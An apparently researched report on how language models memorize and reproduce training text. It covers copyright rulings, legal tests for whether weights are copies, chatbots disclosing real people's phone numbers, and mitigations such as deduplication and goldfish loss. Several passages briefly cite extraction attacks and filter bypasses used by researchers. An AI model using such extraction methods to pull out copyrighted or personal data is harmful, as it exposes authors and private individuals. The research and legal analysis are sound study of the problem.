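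The judge did not excuse Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle those claims. His ruling on training rests partly on an assumption about the filter that the authors had not challenged. Authors in a future case could dispute how well such filters work, since Ahmed and colleagues deliberately got past the filters in all four commercial systems they tested, including one of Anthropic's.

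Two days after the Bartz ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in the same court. An expert had used adversarial prompts to try to extract the plaintiffs' books from Meta's Llama models, but no model produced more than fifty words and punctuation marks. Chhabria concluded that nobody could use Llama to read the books or otherwise meaningfully access them (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Meta won because the plaintiffs had not proved market harm, which he considered the most important factor. He did not analyse whether the weights were themselves copies.

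The fifty-word finding applies only to the books in that case. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, and A. Feder Cooper, the computer scientist who wrote the earlier essay with Grimmelmann, report a very different result in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*. Llama 3.1 70B generated nearly all of the 304-page *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a short snippet of its opening. The generated text matched the original by 99.2 percent, and most of the differences were in formatting or in British and American spelling. The model also generated hundreds of pages of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from its first sentence.

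Meta had trained on *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, after whom the lawsuit is named, but the same method recovered nothing from the book. Chhabria's finding is therefore compatible with the Harry Potter result. If J. K. Rowling had sued, the evidence about reproduction could have been much worse for Meta.

Chhabria also discussed a harm that does not require reproduction. A model trained on novels could flood the market with new ones and reduce human authors' sales. He thought this theory of "market dilution" could defeat fair use in many cases, but the plaintiffs had offered almost no evidence for it. The US Copyright Office supports the theory, while Lemley and Cooper reject it as contrary to existing case law. If higher courts adopt it, a low rate of copying will be a much weaker defence for training.

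### What the Westlaw ruling adds

A provider can lose a copyright case over the copies it made for training, even if its product never repeats the protected text. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had built a legal search engine. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

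ROSS had trained its system on about 25,000 memos that paired legal questions with passages from court opinions. The memo writers took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to opinions in its Westlaw database. The trial court compared the headnotes, questions and opinions, and found that no reasonable juror could deny the copying of 2,243 headnotes. ROSS's customers never saw the headnotes, because the search engine returned only passages from the opinions, which are not copyrighted.

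In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explained that Westlaw's headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that ROSS had used them for a highly similar purpose, hoping to compete directly with Westlaw. ROSS had advertised its product as an alternative, and some law firms had switched. The judge treated the dispute as an ordinary copyright case despite the new technology.

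The ruling may help authors and newspapers less than it first seems to. Before the decision, Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that ROSS's system was not generative, that it relied on legal summaries with little creativity, and that it competed more directly with the owner of the works. Fair use protects the copying of factual works more readily than the copying of creative ones, so novelists have an advantage that Thomson Reuters lacked. But a general chatbot competes much less directly with a novel than one legal database does with another. Competition with news publishers falls between the two, because some people ask chatbots for the news.

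The decision could also matter for short factual passages in chatbots' answers. Westlaw's editors try to keep headnotes within 800 characters and generally follow the court's own language. Authors Alliance, an organization that supports broad access to authors' work, objects in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, which says that copyright does not protect wording if there are only a few ways to express the idea behind it. Under a narrow view of merger, copyright would protect more of the plain, factual sentences that models often repeat. Courts in New York and California can follow the decision but don't have to, because neither state is in the Third Circuit.

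### The arguments in New York

The New York cases combine claims about training, weights and answers. In its original complaint, The New York Times alleged that the parameters of OpenAI's models "encode retrievable copies" of many training works, and asked the court to order the models destroyed. The Times also argues that the companies' products could replace the newspaper. The publishers say that more copying occurred than the chat logs show.

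OpenAI calls the Times's examples misuse. Like Microsoft, it now also relies on the low counts from the chat logs, about one ChatGPT conversation in a million. In 2025 the court refused to dismiss claims that some outputs were substantially similar to the owners' works. The ruling let the claims continue without deciding whether they were right.

The low counts are good evidence that people don't use ChatGPT to read newspaper articles from the model's memory, which weakens the argument that memorized text replaces subscriptions. They are less relevant to summaries and to text that a chatbot retrieves from the web, both of which can replace a visit to a newspaper's website. The counts also don't excuse the copies that did occur, because US copyright law has no general exception for occasional copying.

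It is less clear who makes the copy in an answer. In 2008 the federal appeals court in New York held that a cable company's customers made the recordings stored on its servers, because they pressed the button to record. OpenAI could use this precedent to argue that users make the copies in ChatGPT's answers. Cooper and Grimmelmann reject the comparison with a video recorder, which copies any programme equally well. A model can reproduce only what it has memorized, and the developer's choices affect what that is. The analogy is weakest for non-adversarial reproduction, because the user who makes the request doesn't know that there is a text to copy.

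Companies tend to avoid discussing what the model holds. According to Cooper and Grimmelmann, Anthropic's brief responding to a lawsuit by music publishers never used the word "memorization", but used "regurgitate" once and forms of "extraction" four times. These words draw attention to the user's request instead of the training.

Not every copied answer infringes copyright. Courts have dismissed the argument that everything a model writes is an infringing adaptation of its training data, because an output must be substantially similar to the protected expression in a particular work to infringe. Repeating a list of the fifty US states or a Virginia Woolf novel that is out of copyright doesn't infringe either. Cooper and Grimmelmann cite two older cases to show that length alone is a poor guide. The phrase "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug was enough to infringe the copyright in the film, while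 the longer phrase "most personal sort of deodorant" had no protection.

### A failure of proof in Delhi

The Delhi High Court considered similar arguments when Asian News International (ANI), an Indian news agency, asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. Justice Amit Bansal refused it on 24 July 2026. He held that OpenAI's temporary storage of ANI's articles for training involved the right of reproduction, but that India's fair dealing exception protected it, according to Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*. Fair dealing resembles fair use but applies only to purposes listed in the statute.

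ANI also failed to prove that ChatGPT had reproduced its articles verbatim. The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win* reports that OpenAI had already trained the models before ANI published the articles it submitted as evidence. Even a perfect match would therefore have suggested that the model had retrieved the text or learned it from an earlier source. The judge also found no economic harm, because the companies work in different sectors, and emphasized the benefits of language models for education, research and accessibility.

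The findings are provisional and do not bind the court's final decision. They also concern storage during training, so they don't settle whether a trained model that has memorized an article is a copy. The results in Munich and Delhi may differ as much because of the evidence as because of the law. GEMA asked the models for well-known lyrics that predated their training and received them, while ANI submitted articles that the models could not have learned.

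### When does a model count as a copy?

US courts have not decided whether a model's weights can be a copy of a memorized work. The Copyright Act defines copies as material objects in which a work is "fixed" and from which people can perceive, reproduce or communicate it, directly or with the help of a machine. A work is fixed if its embodiment is permanent or stable enough to let people do this for more than a transitory period.

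The definition also requires the embodiment to be made by the author or with the author's authority, so if it is read literally, an unauthorized copy would not be a copy. Courts ignore this drafting flaw, but Lemley and Cooper conclude from it that the statute's wording alone can't settle how the law applies to models.

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model is a copy of any work it has memorized. In their view, what matters in copyright law is what one can get out of an object, not how the object stores it. A storage drive that holds *Barbie* is a copy of the film, even though nobody can watch the film by looking at the drive's electric charges. Similarly, it should not matter that a model's parameters are just numbers, or that nobody can point to the ones that hold a particular article. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that player-piano rolls were not copies of sheet music because they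 were parts of a machine. Congress gave songwriters rights over the rolls a year later, and the current definition of a copy covers any method of fixing a work "now known or later developed".

Random sampling does not change their answer. A model that repeats a training text in 10 percent of its answers to a prompt still contains the text when it answers differently. The probability only has to be high enough to rule out coincidence. They also distinguish whether a model has memorized a work from whether anyone knows that it has. Scrolls buried by Vesuvius, for example, contained their texts for centuries before researchers found a way to read them without unrolling them.

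Lemley and Cooper accept the technical account of memorization but expect courts to adopt a narrower legal test. In their view, a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting the work is straightforward. They compare models with other things that can produce a text:

- A compressed music file is a copy, even if it has lost some detail, because it produces the same song every time.
- Microsoft Word contains every letter needed to write *Hamlet*, but it is not a copy of the play, because the user would have to supply the words.
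- A game such as *No Man's Sky* generates planets when the player arrives. The planets probably don't exist in the game as fixed works before then.

*Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B is most like the compressed file. Given any 50 tokens of the book, the model produces the next 50 with more than 95 percent probability, and a fixed procedure recovers nearly the whole text every time. Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably call this a copy. They think a court would probably not say the same of *Sandman Slim*, since thousands of attempts recover nothing substantial.

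Works that appear only after hundreds or thousands of attempts are harder to classify. Suppose a prompt produces a passage from a book once in 1,000 attempts. Nobody would say that the model already contains the other 999 answers as finished texts, so it seems inconsistent to say that about the copied passage. On this view, the model contains what it needs to produce the passage, but the copy is made only when the model writes the answer.

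Lemley and Cooper also present the counterargument. The copied passage may have a probability of one in 1,000, while each other answer has a probability of one in 100 million. Another 1,000 attempts would then probably produce 999 new answers, but the copied passage might well appear again. This difference is real and comes from the training. They nevertheless think that there is probably no copy in the legal sense if it takes thousands of attempts to obtain the text.

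Their test is hard to apply in practice because how easily a text can be extracted depends on the method. Beam search, for example, keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step instead of sampling one token at a time. It can reliably find a passage with a probability of only 0.1 percent, provided that every alternative is much less likely. A model could therefore start to count legally as a copy when researchers publish a better technique, even though its weights have not changed. Under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, it would have been a copy from the start.

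Cooper and Grimmelmann's reading fits the words "now known or later developed" better, but the narrower test avoids treating every trace of a text as a stored work. Lemley discloses in the article that he has represented defendants in several of these lawsuits, including Bartz and Kadrey. He and Cooper would prefer a rule that applies only to infringing outputs and not to the weights, but they doubt that current law allows it. Courts have long protected unpublished letters, for example, so a work does not have to reach the public for copyright to apply.

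### What follows if the model is a copy

If a model is a copy of the works it has memorized, the developer may have infringed even if no user ever receives the text. Each new copy of the weights would be a new copy of those works, which would be especially serious for companies such as Meta that let anyone download their models. A court could also order a company to stop using a model or destroy it.

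Treating the model itself as a copy could sharply increase the number of works infringed. Statutory damages in the United States depend on that number, not on how many copies the defendant made. If OpenAI's models counted as copies of just 1 percent of the 10.8 million works in the New York news cases, the usual minimum of $750 per work would total about $81 million. The 24 matches in OpenAI's sample of chat logs would lead to a minimum of $18,000, assuming each match involved a different article. This comparison is rough because the sample covers a small part of ChatGPT's use and a court might count a whole newspaper issue as one work.

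Even if a court found that the model is a copy, the provider would not necessarily be liable. Copyright law disregards trivial copying, and courts have excused film-makers when a protected work appeared only briefly or out of focus in the background. Lemley and Cooper suggest that text in a model could be trivial in this sense if users can't practically extract it, though they acknowledge that no court has extended the rule that far. The provider could also argue fair use, which Cooper and Grimmelmann consider a better way to excuse a model than denying that it contains a copy. A court could then consider how the company uses the model and how well it prevents copied text from reaching users.

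### A passage that appears once in a million answers

Suppose a distinctive 50-token passage makes up a substantial part of a short article, and that a chatbot repeats it in one of every million ordinary answers. The rate alone does not show how well the model has memorized the passage, because two very different models can produce the same rate:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an answer reaches the opening | 1 in 950,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
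| Chance that it then completes the passage | 95% | 0.1% |
| Rate in ordinary answers | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Copy under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition? | Yes | Yes |
| Copy under Lemley and Cooper's test? | Probably | Doubtful |

Under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, both models are copies, because coincidence cannot explain the rate. Even when given the preceding text, models assigned probabilities between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻¹⁶ to 50-token passages from books published after the models were trained. One in a million is ten billion times the highest of these probabilities. The result would be different for a stock phrase.

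Under Lemley and Cooper's test, whether a model is a copy depends on how easily someone can deliberately extract the passage. Model A almost always completes the passage when given its opening, so the passage is easy to extract even though ordinary users almost never see it. With Model B, a person who types in the opening needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of getting the rest. A court following this test would probably find no copy in Model B, unless beam search or a similar method recovered the passage reliably.

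If the chatbot gives a billion answers, about a thousand people receive the passage without looking for it, and some of them may publish it. Each of those thousand answers contains a new copy, whatever a court decides about the weights. The Munich court's reasoning would make the provider responsible for these copies, while US law on this point is unsettled. The rarity of the passage supports a defence based on triviality or fair use, since nobody would send hundreds of thousands of ordinary requests to read part of an article, but this reasoning applies only to people who are looking for the text.

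The owner would also have to prove the copying happened. GEMA could type in the name of a song and show the judges the result. An owner who did not know which requests produce the passage could test the chatbot thousands of times and find nothing. They would then need the provider's logs or a user who had published the text.

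## What does it mean for people whose personal data was in the training text?

A chatbot can give away a private phone number by repeating only a few digits, whereas repeating a few words of a novel rarely infringes copyright. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so even short or unoriginal text can qualify. A Spanish mobile number has nine digits, so a model could include a memorized one in every answer without raising its overlap rate, which counts only matches of at least 50 characters.

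A single answer containing a home address can endanger someone if it reaches a stalker, even if the address was already public. By comparison, a newspaper loses little when one reader in a million receives thirty words of an old article. Someone who publishes a phone number in an advertisement for a used car doesn't expect a chatbot to give it to a pharmacy's customers. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, lists factors these authorities may consider when they judge people's reasonable expectations. These include the website the data came from, its privacy settings, and whether people know that their data is online.

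Short strings are also easier to reproduce than long ones. If a model writes a nine-digit number as three tokens and gives each a probability of 0.9, the whole number has a probability of 0.73. A 50-token passage with the same probability per token has a probability of about 0.005. But most private numbers appear in very few documents, and models mainly memorize text that is repeated many times. The people most at risk are probably those whose details recur, for example in the header of every message in a published email archive.

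### What researchers have counted

Extraction studies, including the attack on ChatGPT by Nasr and colleagues, have recovered real people's contact details. Aerni and colleagues used benign prompts and found 7 to 15 percent overlap, but they counted overlap of any kind and did not measure personal data separately. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted personal data in chatbots' answers to a broad set of ordinary requests, so there is no comparable figure for personal data.

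The closest result comes from *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026). The researchers prompted GPT-J-6B, an older open model, 5,000 times with a blank email header, which had nothing after "From:", "To:" and "Subject:". On average over three runs, the replies contained 374 different email addresses that appear in the Enron emails in the model's training data, or about one new address for every 13 prompts.

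The test is extraction with an unusually simple prompt, although the paper calls such prompts ordinary. The researchers were looking for training data, and few people send a chatbot a blank email header. GPT-J is also a base model, and the Enron archive repeats many of the same addresses. The result shows that a suitable format can be enough to make the model reproduce real contact details, but it doesn't show how often this happens when someone asks for help with a letter.

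The study also shows why it is difficult to count the real email addresses in a model's answers. A model asked to continue "please send an email to" almost always writes something that looks like an address, whether or not the address exists. Software can recognize the format in millions of answers, but the researchers needed the training data to check which addresses were real.

A model that gives someone's real email address may not have memorized it. If a prompt mentions Anna Kovac and asks for her email address, a model can guess anna.kovac@gmail.com without having seen it. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) measures how much each correct detail overlaps with cues like these in the prompt. The researchers tested multilingual models with 560 million to 13 billion parameters and found only a handful of correct details in many languages. One set of results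 has five correct email addresses and ten correct phone numbers for Azerbaijani, and one email address and three phone numbers for Arabic. The average overlap with the cues in these two languages was between 0.85 and 0.93, so the prompts already contained most of the material.

English prompts raised the rate of correct email addresses by only about 0.04 percent, and most of the additional ones were Gmail addresses. The researchers suspect that the word "mail" in the English prompts led the models to guess "gmail". Counts of personal data that ignore such cues will therefore overstate memorization. A correctly guessed address may be just as unwelcome to its owner as a memorized one.

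### Private numbers in answers about businesses

Researchers haven't measured how often models reproduce personal data in ordinary use, so most of the evidence comes from people who received unexpected calls. In June 2025 Barry Smethurst, a WhatsApp user in Britain, asked Meta's AI assistant for a train company's contact details and received a private individual's phone number. *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025), an entry in the AI incident database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), classifies the case as harm that has already occurred. The entry's text is AI-generated and gives no source for the number.

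Meta's assistant also gave out the phone number of Rob Price, a technology correspondent at Business Insider. Futurism reports that strangers added him to a WhatsApp group and asked him questions in Spanish, and that he noticed his number was saved under the name "Meta AI". The cause is unclear. One guess is that the model or a search tool found his number beside an article about technology companies, since many journalists publish their numbers so that sources can reach them.

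A software developer in Israel began receiving customer service calls because Gemini was giving out his number, according to Gizmodo (2026), which cites an article by Eileen Guo in MIT Technology Review. Gizmodo's reporter then tested several chatbots, and ChatGPT gave out the reporter's address and phone number. Unlike the developer's callers, who only wanted to reach a company, the reporter was looking for personal details. Researchers at the University of Washington are studying how people can use chatbots to find information about individuals, according to *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026) from the university's Security and Privacy Research Lab.

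The most detailed case appears in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no deja de recomendar* (Pérez Colomé, 2026). Fernando, a 39-year-old Spanish engineer, received at least eight misdirected calls and messages between August and October 2026. The first came from a woman who demanded a refund for an order from an online pharmacy. When Fernando explained that he was a private individual, she sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash gave his number as the pharmacy's. Other people wanted a used mountain bike, a car wash or news of an order of mangoes. Gemini Flash was the source in most of the cases Fernando could trace, but a Russian cook looking for restaurant work had received the number from ChatGPT.

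The callers lost privacy too. One woman, who thought she was writing to a clinic, asked Fernando about a gynaecological laser treatment, and her message came with her name and photograph. He blocked her number. Someone less considerate could have kept or shared the message.

### Memorization, retrieval or invention

Fernando has had the number since 2021 and suspects that it once belonged to a business. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, finds it plausible that the assistants took it from pages that link it to businesses. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests instead that the models generated the number without any such record. Elia (2026) reports both explanations in *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* and notes that nobody has established the cause. According to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's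 personal phone number* (2026), Google told El País that the number might be a hallucination, meaning false information that a model presents as fact.

An exact match is much weaker evidence of copying for a phone number than for a long passage. Spanish mobile numbers begin with 6 or 7, so there are at most 200 million of them. If about 60 million are in use, about three in ten invented numbers will reach somebody. A single wrong number, as in the WhatsApp case, could therefore easily be one that the model invented and that happened to belong to a real person.

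Eight contacts are harder to explain this way. Suppose chatbots sent people to a million invented Spanish mobile numbers in those three months, with every possible number equally likely. About one person in the country would be contacted three times, and almost certainly nobody would be contacted eight times. Not all of Fernando's callers confirmed that they had used a chatbot, but if most of them did, something must have made his number more likely than others. The cause could be a web page or a tendency of the model, since, as Hernández-Orallo points out, language models don't produce all digits equally often.

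The other clues conflict. The businesses were unrelated, which makes a single old listing a less likely source, because a listing would connect the number with one company. Two companies' models gave the same number, which might suggest a common source on the web, but models trained on similar text may also tend to produce similar digits. A conventional Google search for the number found nothing. That makes retrieval from a current page less likely, but the developers could have copied the number for training from a page that has since disappeared.

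Several tests could separate the explanations:

| Test | Memorization | Retrieval | Invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the pages the answer cites | The number need not be there | The number is on one of them | The number is not there |
| Switch web search off and ask many times | The number keeps appearing | The number disappears | It appears rarely, unless the model favours its digits |
| Search the training data | The number is there | It may or may not be there | It may be there by coincidence |
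| Compare its probability with that of similar numbers | Much higher | Not higher without the page | About the same |

Anyone can try the first two tests, but the others usually require the provider's help. The last one adapts the method that Cooper and colleagues used for Wikipedia passages. A provider could take 9,999 valid numbers that don't occur in the training data and compare how likely the model is to write each one, or Fernando's number, after the same question. If Fernando's number ranks first, the estimated chance of that result without memorization is one in 10,000. The comparison numbers would need digit patterns similar to those in Fernando's number, because the model might also assign a higher probability to a number that is merely easy to remember.

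A model can also attach a memorized number to the wrong owner. It may have learned the digits from one page and the pharmacy's name from another, then combined them. The number and name are memorized but the pairing is invented, so a search of the training data for the two together would miss it.

### Do the weights contain personal data?

European privacy authorities have disagreed about whether a trained model itself contains personal data. *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a July 2024 discussion paper from the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, concludes that it does not. If this is right, a company that only stores a language model on its server is not processing personal data, and people have no right to have anything deleted from the model.

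The Commissioner's main argument is about tokens. A typical tokenizer splits the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model uses the same pieces in other words. The weights capture patterns such as "ller" following "Mü" more often than "he" does in certain contexts. In the Commissioner's view, this is a fact about language, not about a woman called Mia Müller. European courts have treated codes such as vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but those codes are meant to identify a particular person or object, and tokens are not. The paper also cites the Danish authority, which had compared a model to a statistical report.

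The argument about tokens goes too far, because it would also imply that no model contains any particular text, even one it can reliably reproduce. A single token contains no information about anyone, but the same is true of a single letter in a paper file. The model's ability to put the tokens in the right order with high probability is what matters. The Munich court rejected a similar defence in the song lyrics case, although it was applying copyright law.

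The Commissioner also argues that models usually reveal personal data only in targeted attacks. Under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, information does not count as personal data if identifying the person would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. Attacking a model requires expertise, and checking the results requires the training data, which developers rarely publish. The 200 dollars that Nasr and colleagues spent on queries does not include this work.

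Ordinary use poses a problem for this argument. The pharmacy's customer obtained Fernando's number without any expertise, and Fernando could tell it was his without seeing the training data. But the Commissioner is right that a plausible personal detail in an answer doesn't prove that the model memorized it, and Fernando's case doesn't either.

Three months later, in October 2024, another German authority, in Baden-Württemberg, took a different view. It noted that data in the form of numbers can still identify people, and that providers must therefore assess whether third parties could receive personal data in the output, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. The law firm VISCHER takes a position in between. It regards the prompt as the means of identification, so whether a model contains personal data depends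 on whether anyone is reasonably likely to use a prompt that would draw out the data in a given application. By this reasoning, the same weights could contain personal data in a public chatbot but not in a program that only sorts invoices.

The EDPB adopted its opinion on 17 December 2024, after Ireland's authority had asked for a common position. It rejects the idea that every model is automatically anonymous. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, even if the developer never intended the model to give out information about people. A model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data was used in training:

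- the likelihood that someone can extract that person's data directly from the model, including by methods based on probability
- the likelihood of obtaining the data through queries, "intentionally or not"

The test covers non-adversarial reproduction because it includes the words "intentionally or not", so a developer cannot satisfy it by showing only that attacks fail. An average over all people isn't enough either, because one person's details may be far easier to obtain than everyone else's. The EDPB also expects national authorities to consider the means that people are reasonably likely to use, including the cost of those means. A model open to the public may therefore need stricter testing than one that only a company's employees can use.

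The opinion does not say how small a likelihood has to be to count as insignificant. A disclosure that is very unlikely for any single user can still happen many times across a billion answers, so regulators could reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they consider one user or all users.

| | Hamburg Commissioner, July 2024 | EDPB, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Do the weights contain personal data? | No | It depends on the model |
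| Why does an accidental disclosure matter? | The GDPR applies to the output | It is also evidence that the model is not anonymous |
| Can unlawful training affect later use of the model? | No | Yes, unless the model is anonymous |

The two positions are closer on the last point than they look. The EDPB agrees that unlawful training should not affect the later use of an anonymous model, provided that running it involves no personal data. But it wants evidence that the model is anonymous, such as records of how the developer selected and filtered the data and tests for the repetition of training text. Passing a test shows only that the model withstands that kind of attack. If an authority can't confirm from the documentation that the model is anonymous, it can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

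An answer can be wrong and still involve personal data. The EDPB notes that models may produce inaccurate personal data because they infer it statistically. Fernando's number was real, but its connection with the pharmacy was false. If his number was never in the training data, the EDPB's test of anonymity doesn't cover him, because the test concerns people whose data the developer used. He could still object to the answers. Even the Hamburg Commissioner accepts that people can demand access to personal data in a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and can have it corrected or, where the conditions are met, erased.

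### Why erasure is difficult

A company can delete a customer's phone number from a database by removing one entry, but a model's weights have no entry for a person. The weights that make a model likely to produce a particular phone number also help it write other numbers, dates and prices. The Hamburg Commissioner observes that nobody can adjust the weights for a single purpose without risking the model's overall function. Deleting the source document from the training dataset is easy but doesn't change a model already trained on it.

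The most direct solution is to train a new model without the person's data. For a large chatbot, this costs far too much to repeat for every removal request, and it works only if the developer finds every copy of the data. An email address may appear in replies, forwarded messages and reposted pages, sometimes with small differences. Retraining experiments by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed that deleting only the exact copies is not enough.

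Proving that an erasure has worked is also difficult. If a model gives out a number in one of every million answers to a certain question, a tester has to collect about three million answers for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Another question might produce the number more often. If the developer has already published the weights, other people may keep using copies that still contain the number.

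Providers can instead use an output filter to stop a phone number from reaching users. This may be the fastest help for someone who receives calls every week, but the number stays in the model's weights, and the filter must store it in some form to recognize it. If the chatbot retrieves the number from a website, changing the model won't help while the page remains available.

Petrini says that Fernando can use his rights under the GDPR to ask Google and OpenAI to remove his number. What the companies would have to do depends on why the models output the number, which nobody has yet established. If the models invented it, there is no training record to delete, and a model trained from scratch might produce the same digits again.

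## What reduces it, and where does each remedy fail?

Developers can reduce copying at every stage, from assembling the training data to checking finished answers. Early remedies reduce how much text a model memorizes. Later ones make memorized text less likely to reach a user but leave it in the weights, so they do little to help a provider if a court treats the weights themselves as a copy.

### Removing duplicates from the data

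Models memorize repeated text far more readily than text that appears once, so the obvious first step is to delete the repeats. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) tried two ways to do this on C4, a collection of 360 million web documents. C4's makers had already removed duplicates once, yet it still contained 61,036 copies of a 61-word sentence about wedding ideas.

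The first method uses a suffix array to find every string of at least 50 tokens that occurs more than once, then deletes the extra copies. It marked about 7 percent of C4's tokens as duplicated. The second method looks for whole documents that are nearly identical, such as flight advertisements that differ only in cities and dates. Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so the method estimates their similarity from short signatures. Let s be the number of five-token runs that two documents share, divided by the number of different runs in the two together. The probability that the method selects the pair for a closer comparison is

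1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The probability that deduplication flags two documents as a possible match is 99.5 percent when their similarity s is 0.8, about 30 percent when it is 0.7 and less than 2 percent when it is 0.6. Two documents that share much of their wording can therefore both stay in the data.

Lee and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the original data and another on each cleaned version. Each model then wrote 100,000 texts without a prompt. The table shows the share of each model's output tokens that belonged to exact copies of training text at least 50 tokens long.

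| Training data | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated 50-token strings removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Copying fell by a factor of ten or more after one pass. The models trained on cleaned data predicted new text at least as well as the original model, and a smaller dataset makes training cheaper. But when the researchers prompted the cleaned models with the first 32 tokens of a document, the models still copied more often from documents that had duplicates in the original data.

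One reason is that no method finds every duplicate. Carlini and colleagues point out that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes must be imperfect, and that "duplicate" has several valid definitions. The copies a method misses still add to memorization. *Merlin* (2026) reports that Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye found near-duplicates add about 0.8 times as much as exact ones.

Deduplication was less effective in another family of models, Pythia. Nasr and colleagues found that it only slightly reduced the total amount of text they could extract, and that it seemed to have increased the rate at which the models emitted training text. They blame coarse deduplication, but that may not be the whole explanation, because removing whole documents worked nearly as well as removing strings in the C4 experiment.

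Deduplication may also delete a credit line that appears with many articles but leave the articles themselves, so a model could learn the text without its attribution. Lee and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it.

### Training on openly licensed text

Developers can also train only on text that its authors allow others to reuse. This does little to prevent copying, as the results for Comma showed, but it changes the consequences. Someone who unknowingly publishes a paragraph from a public-domain book infringes no copyright. If the text has an attribution licence, adding the author's name may be enough, but the user first has to find out who the author is.

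*Apertus* used permissively licensed code and excluded websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025. It applied these opt-outs to pages collected in earlier years too, whereas most datasets respect at best the rules in force on the day of the crawl. It also removed personal data, which openly licensed text can still contain. But a website's opt-out does not cover copies of its articles on other sites, and people sometimes publish text under licences they had no right to grant.

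This remedy leaves less training data to choose from. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues, whose audits of Mimir found little memorization, had to generate synthetic replacements for datasets that did not meet their criteria.

### The goldfish loss

In ordinary training, a model learns to predict every token of a passage, which is how it can come to know the passage by heart. The goldfish loss leaves some of the tokens out. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, define it as

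loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ × log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Here xᵢ is the i-th token of the text, Gᵢ is 1 if that token counts toward the loss and 0 otherwise, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. If every Gᵢ is 1, the result is the ordinary loss.

Take the following sentence, and treat each word as one token. The goldfish loss might omit the words in bold:

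My grandmother kept **seventeen** clocks in the **kitchen** and wound them **every** Sunday.

The model still gets "seventeen" as input when it learns to predict "clocks", but it never learns to predict "seventeen" itself, so when it later writes the sentence it may well put "several" there instead. Suppose it gives each learned word a probability of 0.99, and gives the three words it didn't learn to predict, "seventeen", "kitchen" and "every", probabilities of 0.02, 0.3 and 0.7. Once it has written "My", the chance that it copies the rest of the sentence exactly is about 0.4 percent. With ordinary training, if every word had a probability of 0.99, the chance would be 89 percent.

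The omitted words have to be the same each time the passage occurs, because otherwise the model would learn from one copy the words omitted from another. Hans and colleagues therefore compute a number from the preceding tokens (13 in their suggested setting) and omit the next token if the number falls below a threshold. The same article on two websites then has the same gaps, even if the headlines and advertisements differ.

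In an extreme test, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over the same 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorized 84 of them word for word with ordinary training and none with the goldfish loss, which left out a quarter of the tokens. In a more realistic test, they mixed 2,000 Wikipedia passages, each repeated 50 times, into 20 billion tokens of training data. When the loss left out a quarter or a third of the tokens, the model's continuations were about as close to the originals as those of a model that had never trained on the passages.

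If the goldfish loss omits a quarter of the tokens, a model has to process 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion. But omitting far fewer can also work. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports tests with 2 percent of tokens omitted, the rate Apertus's developers also used. After 128 repetitions, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model reproduced more than 95 percent of most 500-token continuations in the right order. Models trained with the goldfish loss stayed below 40 percent, and their benchmark results were as good or better.

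These tests looked for long copies, and the method is much less effective against short ones. When 2 percent of tokens are omitted, a string of twelve tokens, about the length of a 50-character match, has no gap in 78 percent of cases, so the overlap rate might hardly change. A three-token phone number has no gap in 94 percent of cases.

A model that knows legal English can also probably guess a missing word in a software licence, so the texts that models copy most readily may be the hardest to protect this way. Hans and colleagues acknowledge that near-duplicates are another weakness. A changed word alters the gaps that follow it, so the model can learn from one version what another leaves out.

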